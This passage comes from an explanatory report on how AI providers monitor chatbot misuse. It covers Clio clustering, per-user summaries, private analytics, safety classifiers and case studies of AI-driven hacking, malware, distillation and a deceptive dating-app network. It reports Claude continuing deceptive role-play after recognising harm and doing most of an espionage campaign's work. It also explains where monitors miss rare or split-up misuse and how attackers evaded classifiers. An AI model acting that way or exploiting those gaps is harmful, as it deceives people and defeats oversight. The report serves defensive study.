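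The keyword requests broke no rule individually. The role-play did, but Anthropic does not usually ban an account for one such violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Several of the schemes varied their wording enough to get past a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped them because it compares meanings. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so it is hard to judge how much work it took to find these schemes.

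Anthropic also uses Clio when it expects surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. Staff used the results to adjust their safeguards and act against some accounts. Before the US elections that November, Anthropic picked out conversations that related even loosely to US politics, clustered them, and had staff review the clusters. Most were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led to further Clio runs, limited reading of conversations and, in some cases, bans. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which was a familiar violation of its rules.

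Clio can also reveal errors in existing classifiers. Using 500,000 conversations from late October and early November 2024, the team compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures were mostly consistent (a correlation of 0.71), and where they differed, one of them was probably wrong.

The classifiers were too strict with requests for help with CVs, perhaps because the many personal details made these requests look like attempts to track someone. They also flagged programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on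 sensitive themes.

This comparison uses Claude's concern score as the ground truth. If Claude and the classifiers both miss a kind of harm, the two numbers agree and the cluster looks fine.

### Where rare misuse disappears

Suppose that, in the invented example, Clio drops every cluster with fewer than five conversations. This removes the knee patients and the job applications, including a small coordinated scheme. Only the gardening cluster is left. It contains the most worrying of the twelve requests, the question about plants that make people ill, but nobody would look for it there.

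A safety run has no minimum, so it would keep the knee patients. The plant question would probably still be grouped with the shrubs and tomatoes, because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster. If it scored 4 for concern and the other four scored 1, the cluster's average would be 1.6. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters below 1.75 off the published chart of classifier errors, so this one would not have appeared there. In a cluster of 100, one such question would raise the average to only 1.03. An investigator could list every conversation that scored 4 or 5, but that is ordinary classification, and it works only when the model can detect the harm from a single conversation.

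The cluster's name is unlikely to reflect a few cases of misuse, because Anthropic asks for names that fit most of the summaries. The model that chooses the name also reads only a sample of them. If 5 of a cluster's 1,000 conversations are misuse and the model reads 50 summaries at random, there is about a 77% chance that it reads none of the 5. Sampling can also miss misuse earlier, when conversations are selected for the run. If a run covers 1% of traffic, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it includes none of a user's 100 harmful conversations.

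Raising k would produce more clusters and make each one smaller. A small scheme would be easier to see, but there would be more to review, and the extra clusters would mostly split common subjects into near-duplicates. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers describes two more ways to miss misuse. Roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but Clio puts each one in a single cluster, so a harmful request in a long chat about something else may be filed under the other subject. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so a pattern missing from one run may appear in the next. Running Clio twice seems an easy precaution.

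Clio can also make conversations look more harmful than they are. Anthropic says that its prompts favour *recall*, the share of all real misuse that a method finds, even though this produces more false alarms. Cluster names tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations, so legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even in harmless conversations. A hunter can tolerate these errors, since a bad label only wastes some reading time, but counting harmful clusters will overestimate how common misuse is.

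In the Imperial College audit, the auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. Anthropic later said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. A higher minimum makes such links harder to find, but it also hides more small schemes from the researchers.

### Summaries of one user's activity

A second Anthropic method has a better chance than Clio of finding misuse that only one person is committing, because it examines each user closely instead of searching for what many users share. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described it in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. They wanted to catch activity such as click farms, which defraud advertisers with fake clicks. A single request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site, so a click farm can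 be recognized only when the requests are repeated.

The method has two stages:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which may include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens that describe the user's intent and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the types of use and the possible harms. It cites the interactions that support its conclusions and assigns a level of harm.

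Staff use the level of harm to decide which reports to read. If a report looks serious, they check the interactions it cites and a random sample of the others. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the model might have cited only the interactions that support the report's conclusion.

Anthropic gives the model a list of harms and tells it to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. Under that second instruction, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. Staff judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour they had found by then was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

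The method's main advantage for rare misuse is that it can find behaviour that only one person engages in. It is weaker against people who divide their work among accounts. If four accounts each wrote one letter from a knee patient, four reports would each describe a harmless letter, whereas Clio would have grouped the letters together. The model also has to identify the activity as harmful, while a person looking at Clio's clusters can notice something that is merely strange.

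Anthropic has since summarised the activity of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Comparing them suggested that high-risk actors now stand out by how they orchestrate their work and no longer by technical skill, and Anthropic updated its classifiers accordingly. This should help it find similar actors, but studying banned accounts can't reveal a type of attacker that both the safeguards and the investigators missed.

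### Adding a mathematical guarantee of privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can change what an analysis publishes. The analysis adds random noise, so that its results would be almost as likely if the record had never existed. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply this to chatbot conversations. In their definition, a randomised analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation and any set of possible results E,

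Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

The definition almost rules out finding a lone case of misuse. Suppose that noise would alert an investigator to a particular conversation once in 10,000 runs even if that conversation had never taken place. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the chance of an alert when the conversation is real is at most e/10,000, or about 3 in 10,000. No algorithm that meets the definition can do better, because an alert about one conversation is the kind of leak the definition forbids. The limit loosens quickly for groups. For ten similar conversations, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the formula no longer prevents discovery, and whether the group shows up depends on how the tool works.

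Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to resemble Clio. It embeds conversations and groups them with a noisy version of k-means. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For the remaining clusters, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the cluster's summary from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation. If the list has no word for a new tactic, the summary cannot describe it properly.

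The team tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics from an ordinary, non-private analysis it also found:

| Setting | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| Weakest privacy | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 27.1% |
| Strictest privacy | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest. Between the two weakest settings, Urania lost only 11% of its summaries but 36% of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that whole types of conversation drop out, but could not tell which. That is a serious gap for a hunter, who would be most interested in the unusual types.

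A model that compared individual summaries nevertheless rated Urania's above the non-private ones 62–70% of the time, so a report can evidently read well even when it leaves out most of the topics.

Urania also protects only individual conversations, so a user with fifty can influence the results much more than a user with one. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a method, tested on consumer complaints and reviews, that protects all of a user's records together by capping how much each user can contribute. The analyst has to fix the list of concepts before looking at the data, so the method can measure the same concepts in different datasets. A provider could use it to see whether fake patient letters are becoming more common, but only after someone has discovered them.

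Google Research's *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* describes a system with the same limitation. It can count a known kind of misuse, but it can't show an investigator an unexpected group of conversations. The system, which Tandon (2026) presented at a conference in June, uses a model to sort transcripts into categories inside secure hardware that runs only approved, public code, and it releases only noisy counts. It gives users a much stronger assurance than Clio does, because outsiders can check which code handles users' data.

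### Versions that anyone can run

Anthropic published Clio's prompts but not its code, so other developers have written their own versions. jxnl's *Kura* is an open-source library for companies that want to know what their chatbot's users need. *Using Language Models to make sense of Chat Data* describes a simplified Clio without the model that checks for personal information. *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer* (Phylliida, 2025) presents a version that runs on the user's own machines, with results for about 400,000 conversations.

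A business that keeps its own usage log can use these tools to look for odd clusters without sending the conversations to anyone else. It can make the clusters very small and read the conversations in them, which is best for finding rare misuse and worst for privacy. But if a scheme uses one account at each of twenty businesses, each business would see only a single odd conversation.

### From a cluster back to an account

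To ban the accounts behind a cluster, someone first has to identify them. Whether Anthropic allows this depends on the purpose of the run. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that research runs give employees no access to raw conversations and never examine a specific person. Safety runs use a different version of Clio, which lets a small number of authorised staff link results to accounts. These runs also cover some traffic from developers who build on Claude, but exclude certain customers, such as trusted organisations with zero data retention.

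In the cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe, designated staff read the conversations in a suspicious cluster in a secure environment before any ban. Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. Human review matters because about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster don't clearly belong there. Automatically banning everyone in a cluster of 1,000 accounts could ban around 30 people who had done something else.

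Research runs sometimes reveal misuse too. In the 2026 pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations, and some of their clusters showed people breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's standard practice is to pass such findings to its Safeguards team, but only in aggregated form. The findings don't identify accounts, so Safeguards has to find the conversations again under its own access rules.

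Hierarchical summaries don't need this second search, because a report usually covers one user from the start. Only the Safeguards team uses them, and Anthropic restricts access to them as it does to the original text.

Google's secure-hardware system gives no way to trace a summary back to its conversations, since no human can see the individual data. Urania falls in between. It matched conversations to summaries for its evaluation but never releases that list, because doing so would break its privacy guarantee, which covers only the published summaries. A provider that also keeps the conversations could still use a summary as a lead and search its log in the usual way, within the legal limits on reading conversations, but differential privacy would not protect the people whose conversations it then read.

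## What makes a misuse pattern new

An odd group of conversations may reveal an old scam that nobody had written a rule for, or a method nobody has seen before. People call both "new", though only the second would surprise a security researcher.

Providers can most usefully define a misuse pattern as new when their current detection rules would not flag enough of it for anyone to recognise it. The Kenyan tweets were new to Anthropic by this definition, although political operators were faking grassroots support long before chatbots existed. A request that an existing classifier blocks is not new, however unusual it is. A pattern can be new to one company but not another, and it stops being new once a rule reliably catches it.

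Whether a misuse pattern is new depends on detection rules, not terms of use. Anthropic's policy prohibits designing weapons, for example, but Anthropic still needs a way to detect who is doing it.

Newness is also a matter of degree. If the existing rules have 90% recall for a pattern, a hunt has little left to find. If they have 1%, it has nearly everything. Investigators can estimate this only after a hunt, by checking how many of the conversations they found had already set off a rule. Companies seldom publish such figures, so an outsider has to ask what changed instead:

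| What is new | Example | What existing rules will probably do |
|---|---|---|
| The actor | Students run a campaign that once took a professional team | Recognise the behaviour, but not the person's accounts or addresses |
| The technique | Malware asks a language model for its next command | Miss it, unless it resembles something older |
| The arrangement | An AI agent carries out a whole break-in from familiar steps | Flag some steps without revealing the operation |
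| The scale | A rival company collects millions of answers a day | Flag single accounts, if they exceed a limit |
| The category of harm | Engineers use a chatbot to write missile guidance software | Miss it, unless someone foresaw that harm |

### New people and larger numbers

A new kind of person is a more interesting finding than a new individual, since any ban can turn up someone the provider hasn't seen before. Anthropic traced GTG-10007, the group that used a decompiler to look for flaws in security appliances, to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations. The French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029 worked alone, got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked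 to a political movement.

Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is an expert estimate, because nobody ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison.

Misuse can grow in scale without any change in method. Anthropic also found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched the code for passwords and keys developers had left there. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Criminals already looked for leaked credentials before AI. Anthropic likewise found no new technique in the dating-app network, which was a much larger version of a romance scam from 2025.

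### Known steps in a new arrangement

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal it calls GTG-2002, whose data extortion campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to scan thousands of VPN access points, collect credentials, move through networks and copy data. Claude then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much they could pay, and wrote the ransom notes, which generally demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of encrypting the victims' files.

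Criminals had done all of these things before. The pattern was new because one person could direct an AI agent through the whole sequence and let it make many of the decisions. In response, Anthropic began developing a classifier for this type of activity and another detection method, which suggests that its existing rules did not cover the combination well.

A month later Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on the model even more. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes this campaign, GTG-1002, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. (Anthropic's 2026 report writes the number as GTG-10002.) The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

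People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. In another, it spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At its peak, the campaign sent several requests per second, faster than anyone could type. Anthropic based the 80–90% figure on this speed, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, but did not publish the calculation, so the figure is best treated as rough.

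The attackers relied mostly on open-source security tools, which they connected to Claude with their own software. Anthropic describes the software's focus as "integration rather than novel capabilities". Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

The extortion and espionage cases happened close together and both used Claude Code, so they could have shown whether a rule written for one arrangement catches the next. But Anthropic says only that the sustained nature of the espionage campaign triggered detection. It does not say whether the classifier it had begun building after the extortion case played any part.

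This arrangement soon stopped being new. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it in every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, partly because anyone can now download a framework for running such attacks. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers' AI agents compromised a cloud resource, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. In November, Google said that attackers were using autonomous frameworks to examine software updates, work out which flaw each update had fixed, and build an attack on that flaw. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said autonomous attacks exploit unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, and do not depend on "groundbreaking methods".

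### Malware that calls a language model

The best candidates for a new technique are programs that consult a language model while they run. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware that gets some of them from a model:

| Malware | What it uses the model for | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands that gather system information and copy documents | Seen in real operations |
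| QUIETVAULT | A search for further passwords and keys on an infected machine | Seen in real operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background it sends a fixed request to a model hosted online, runs whatever commands come back, and sends the collected files to the attackers. The commands do nothing unusual, but their absence from the program is new, and it means a scanner that searches the program for them won't find them.

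This technique may be easier to find in a usage log than on a victim's computer. Because the request is written into the malware, every infected machine sends the model the same prompt, and that repetition is a good indicator. But only a company that receives the requests can search for them. PROMPTSTEAL called an openly available model through the hosting service Hugging Face, so its requests would not have appeared in Google's Gemini logs.

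One version of the PROMPTFLUX malware prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. But the malware's author had switched off a self-modification function in the code, and Google concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a network. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported HONESTCUE, experimental malware that has Gemini write code to download and run more malware. The group also said that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities".

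Malware of this kind still seems to be rare in practice. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, examined 405 samples for the security company Palo Alto Networks. The collection was broad enough to include programs that only borrowed an AI product's name or contained AI-written code. Only 12 of the samples had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint protection. The rest existed only in public collections and test environments, and many were demonstrations or researchers' submissions. The company can't see computers that run other products, so 12 is a minimum, but it is a small share of the 405. McBroom concludes that AI changes how attackers write the code, not how it runs, and that existing defences therefore catch it, though the company sells those defences.

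That conclusion appears to conflict with Anthropic's account of the Russian espionage actor GTG-20006, which had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild any malware the products detected. Anthropic says this threatens defences that depend on "static detections alone", meaning those that look for known features of a file. Both could be right, because McBroom is mainly describing defences that watch what a program does. A rebuilt program that still steals passwords looks different on disk but behaves in much the same way.

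### Weapons software and copied models

Anthropic presents software for conventional weapons as a kind of misuse it has identified since November 2025. Its first case, GTG-87001, is a group in northern Yemen with three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missile designs that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance and control software, and gave several instances of Claude separate jobs in coding, research and review. It also test-fired a rocket and came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong, so Anthropic infers that the test failed.

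GTG-27005, the small team of Russian freelancers, began work on its drone swarm in May 2026. It designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to order a detonation without human approval. The team trained its image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards. It also claimed to have received money from the Russian Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this.

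Governments, United Nations panels and other investigators have long uncovered weapons programmes using recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can see engineers discussing a failed test on the day it happens, which those investigators rarely can. That makes these cases valuable, but it doesn't establish that the misuse began in 2026, because weapons engineers may have used chatbots earlier without anyone noticing.

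Anthropic did not get the category of weapons work from the logs, either. Its investigators were already looking for it, and its safeguards had blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests. By searching, the investigators found actors and learned how far they had got. Anthropic has also launched new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives, which should make similar groups easier to detect.

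The covert copying of models is a harder category to judge. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Developers often do this legitimately, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude covertly and without permission. It gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic counted in 2026 | Period | Average per day |
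|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to help train three versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic argues that this is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a distilled model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic also has a financial reason to class distillation with other misuse, because its own product is being copied.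 The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that Beijing has rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory.

Distillation was no longer a new category of misuse by the time of the Alibaba campaign. OpenAI had been warning about it since early 2025. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models. Anthropic had published its first disclosure in February 2026 and had built classifiers for it. The Alibaba campaign stood out for its scale, which Anthropic says was the largest it has measured.

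More unexpectedly, investigators found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model. One of them, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Moonshot saved at least some of its customers' exchanges with Claude and extracted training data from them. Investigators looking for copying had therefore also found other companies' customers, some of whose activity deserved its own investigation.

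A rule written for one campaign may miss the next because the volume per account can differ widely. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit on each account's volume would have a good chance of catching Alibaba's campaign but almost no chance of catching Moonshot's.

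### What the searches discovered

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations it describes depended on an "entirely novel technique" that defenders had never seen. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices, phishing and other familiar methods.

Parts of the same report seem to contradict this. GTG-50029 broke into websites mainly through a previously undocumented flaw in the publishing software WordPress, which worked against at least four victims. GTG-10007 found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. The zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI is a similar case. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the attacker planned to use the exploit widely and that Google's discovery may have prevented this.

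The contradiction mostly disappears if "technique" means a general method. Breaking into a website through a flaw in its software is an old method, even when nobody knew about the flaw. An unknown flaw matters a great deal to the website's owner, who has no patch to install, but exploiting it doesn't require a new entry in a catalogue of techniques. Anthropic's statement also applies only to its cyber cases, not to the weapons and distillation cases or to malware that calls a model, which Google reported.

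The main discovery was that old methods had become cheap. An attack makes financial sense when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff is greater than the cost. To use invented numbers, suppose an attack on a small company has a 5% chance of earning a $40,000 ransom, so it is worth $2,000 on average. A criminal would expect to lose money by paying $5,000 for skilled labour, but to profit if an AI agent could do the work for $500. Anthropic likewise argues that payoffs have hardly changed, but lower costs make it worthwhile to attack targets that attackers would previously have ignored.

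Making misuse cheaper and easier doesn't always lead to new victims. According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's threat intelligence lead, told Axios that AI lets governments carry out surveillance with less money and effort, but that they still choose the same targets.

A familiar attack arranged in a new way can still be a discovery for someone who writes detection rules. Rules against phishing already exist in some form, but there is no rule for recognising one account that directs several agents through thirty break-ins until someone has seen it happen.

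### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's published cases are a small selection of striking ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group, the 832 accounts whose activity Anthropic summarised after banning them for cyber misuse over a year. It compares their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by tactic, the attacker's immediate goal, such as stealing credentials or getting data out of a network.

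The team extracted the attacker's techniques from each account's summary and matched them to version 18 of the catalogue. This yielded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics. The team also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

The score adds its components. Many risk formulas multiply them, so an actor who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero overall because the impact score would be zero. Adding keeps such cases visible, which suits a company that wants to find them early. The disadvantage is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

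Most actors used Claude to prepare attacks, and 574 actors (69%) used it to develop tools, nearly always including malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for *lateral movement*, or spreading from one compromised machine to others. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors, and no other technique was as good a marker of high risk. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because it gives the most weight to the most harmful techniques, including lateral movement.

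The share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The median actor used 16 techniques in both halves, but actors did a little less tool building and were more active inside victims' networks in the second.

Two traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were only weakly related to risk. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these correlations shows that each sign accounts for only about 7–8% of the variation in risk.

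GTG-1002, for example, received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors. The catalogue can record that an attacker scanned a network, stole a password and copied a database, but it has no entry for an AI agent that decides to do these things in that order, changes its plan when one fails, and continues without human involvement. Guru and colleagues consider this the most dangerous part of the campaign, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add it.

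All 13,873 observations fitted an existing entry in the catalogue, but the study could hardly have shown that attackers were inventing new techniques. The team chose accounts detailed enough to match to the catalogue and extracted techniques for that purpose, so a new technique would probably have been placed under the nearest existing entry or left out. The study is much better evidence of how common the known techniques are.

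### Skill, orchestration and risk

The study, published in June 2026, and Anthropic's September report make similar-sounding but different claims about sophistication. The study found that an actor's skill is a poor guide to risk, while the September report says that an attack's sophistication is a poor guide to who is behind it. Both would follow if AI lets unskilled people carry out advanced attacks. The study's claim is based on correlations across 832 accounts, and the report's on a small number of cases that Anthropic chose because they were notable.

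They also disagree about what now separates the most dangerous actors from the rest. In June it was orchestration, meaning how well an actor gets AI agents to carry out a whole operation. By September, Anthropic had found such orchestration among spies, criminals and hacktivists, and wrote that the main difference between state groups and smaller criminals was now their intent. The report also treats autonomy and harm separately, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

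The later view seems more convincing. Orchestration may have been a good marker when only a few attackers had built the software for it, but it is less useful to investigators now that anyone can download that software. Guru and colleagues expected something similar to happen to the techniques that currently mark high-risk actors. A score that gave autonomy too much weight would also rank a careful human intruder below a noisy automated one.

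Anthropic is developing detection signals for multistep autonomous attacks, which makes sense because the existing catalogue does not describe them. These signals will also flag security professionals who run the same public frameworks as attackers against systems they have permission to test. Anthropic now has a verification programme that lets defenders continue work that attackers also do, so its rules need to depend on who is asking as well as what the agents are doing.

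## Misuse that no single exchange reveals

Several of the operations described so far ran for weeks on a service that automatically screens every request. Sometimes the screening failed. In other cases it worked as designed but missed the misuse, because no single request contained anything it was built to stop.

### How real-time blocking works

On the Claude models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the real-time classifier covers uploaded files, web search results, saved memory and data from connected apps as well as the user's latest message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A user can therefore set off a block with text that someone else wrote.

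An unusually detailed account of such a system comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They built it to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in three steps:

1. A *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, scores the exchange while Claude is writing. For each token, it takes the list of numbers a that Claude has already computed internally and estimates the probability of harm as σ(w·a + b). The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
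2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a small language model reads the prompt and the answer so far.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model. If the result is too high, it stops the answer.

The probe needs little extra compute because it reuses calculations Claude has already made. The team estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

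Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past it with exchanges in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone, so Anthropic switched to a classifier that reads both together. Distributed misuse poses the same problem on a larger scale, with the pieces spread over days or accounts.

A block can come before the answer starts or partway through it, and it doesn't always mean a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable model often answers instead. Some checks are too slow to run on everything before the user sees an answer. OpenAI has a model that reasons about whether content breaks its rules. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that compares such systems, OpenAI uses faster classifiers to choose what this model assesses and sometimes runs it without delaying the answer.

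Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a constitution, a written set of rules describing what to allow and what to block. The classifiers can recognise a listed harm even when the wording differs from the training examples, but their scores don't measure harms that the rules leave out. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic names four subjects, none of which would cover a romance scam: cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

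### Choosing the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the company chooses the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more honest users. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. A company that works this way first decides how many honest users it will turn away, then measures how much misuse it can catch.

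The team compared four versions of its system:

| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attacks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

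The clearest result is the drop in extra computation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the version the company described a year earlier.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the last system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At the older rate, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding no more than one weakness in 198,000 attempts.

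Because misuse is rare, a classifier that refuses only 0.05% of exchanges can still refuse mostly honest users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million exchanges are harmful and the classifier stops 90 of them. It refuses 500 exchanges, so 410 of the refusals affect honest users. The ten harmful exchanges it misses would go uncounted, so companies estimate recall from test attacks rather than real traffic.

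The average also doesn't show whose questions get blocked. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first version of the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26.05% of questions from an expert one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5, which can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought that missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Fable 5 can now answer most everyday questions about symptoms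 and lab results, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

### Operations made of ordinary requests

Three operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 fit the definition of distributed misuse to different degrees.

The dating-app network, GTG-15001, best fits the description of misuse that no single exchange reveals. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps aimed at Americans and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps would seem authentic. Once users had used up their quota, they had to buy coins to keep chatting.

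The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. But Anthropic's statement that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange is slightly too strong. The studio told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

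These were only hints, because a companion app whose users know they are talking to an AI might give the same instructions to keep the fiction going. The decisive evidence was in the studio's advertising, which showed what it had told its customers. Message volume would not have revealed the misuse either. The personas' 2.36 million messages averaged at most 94 per person over the two weeks, which would not be unusual for a companion app.

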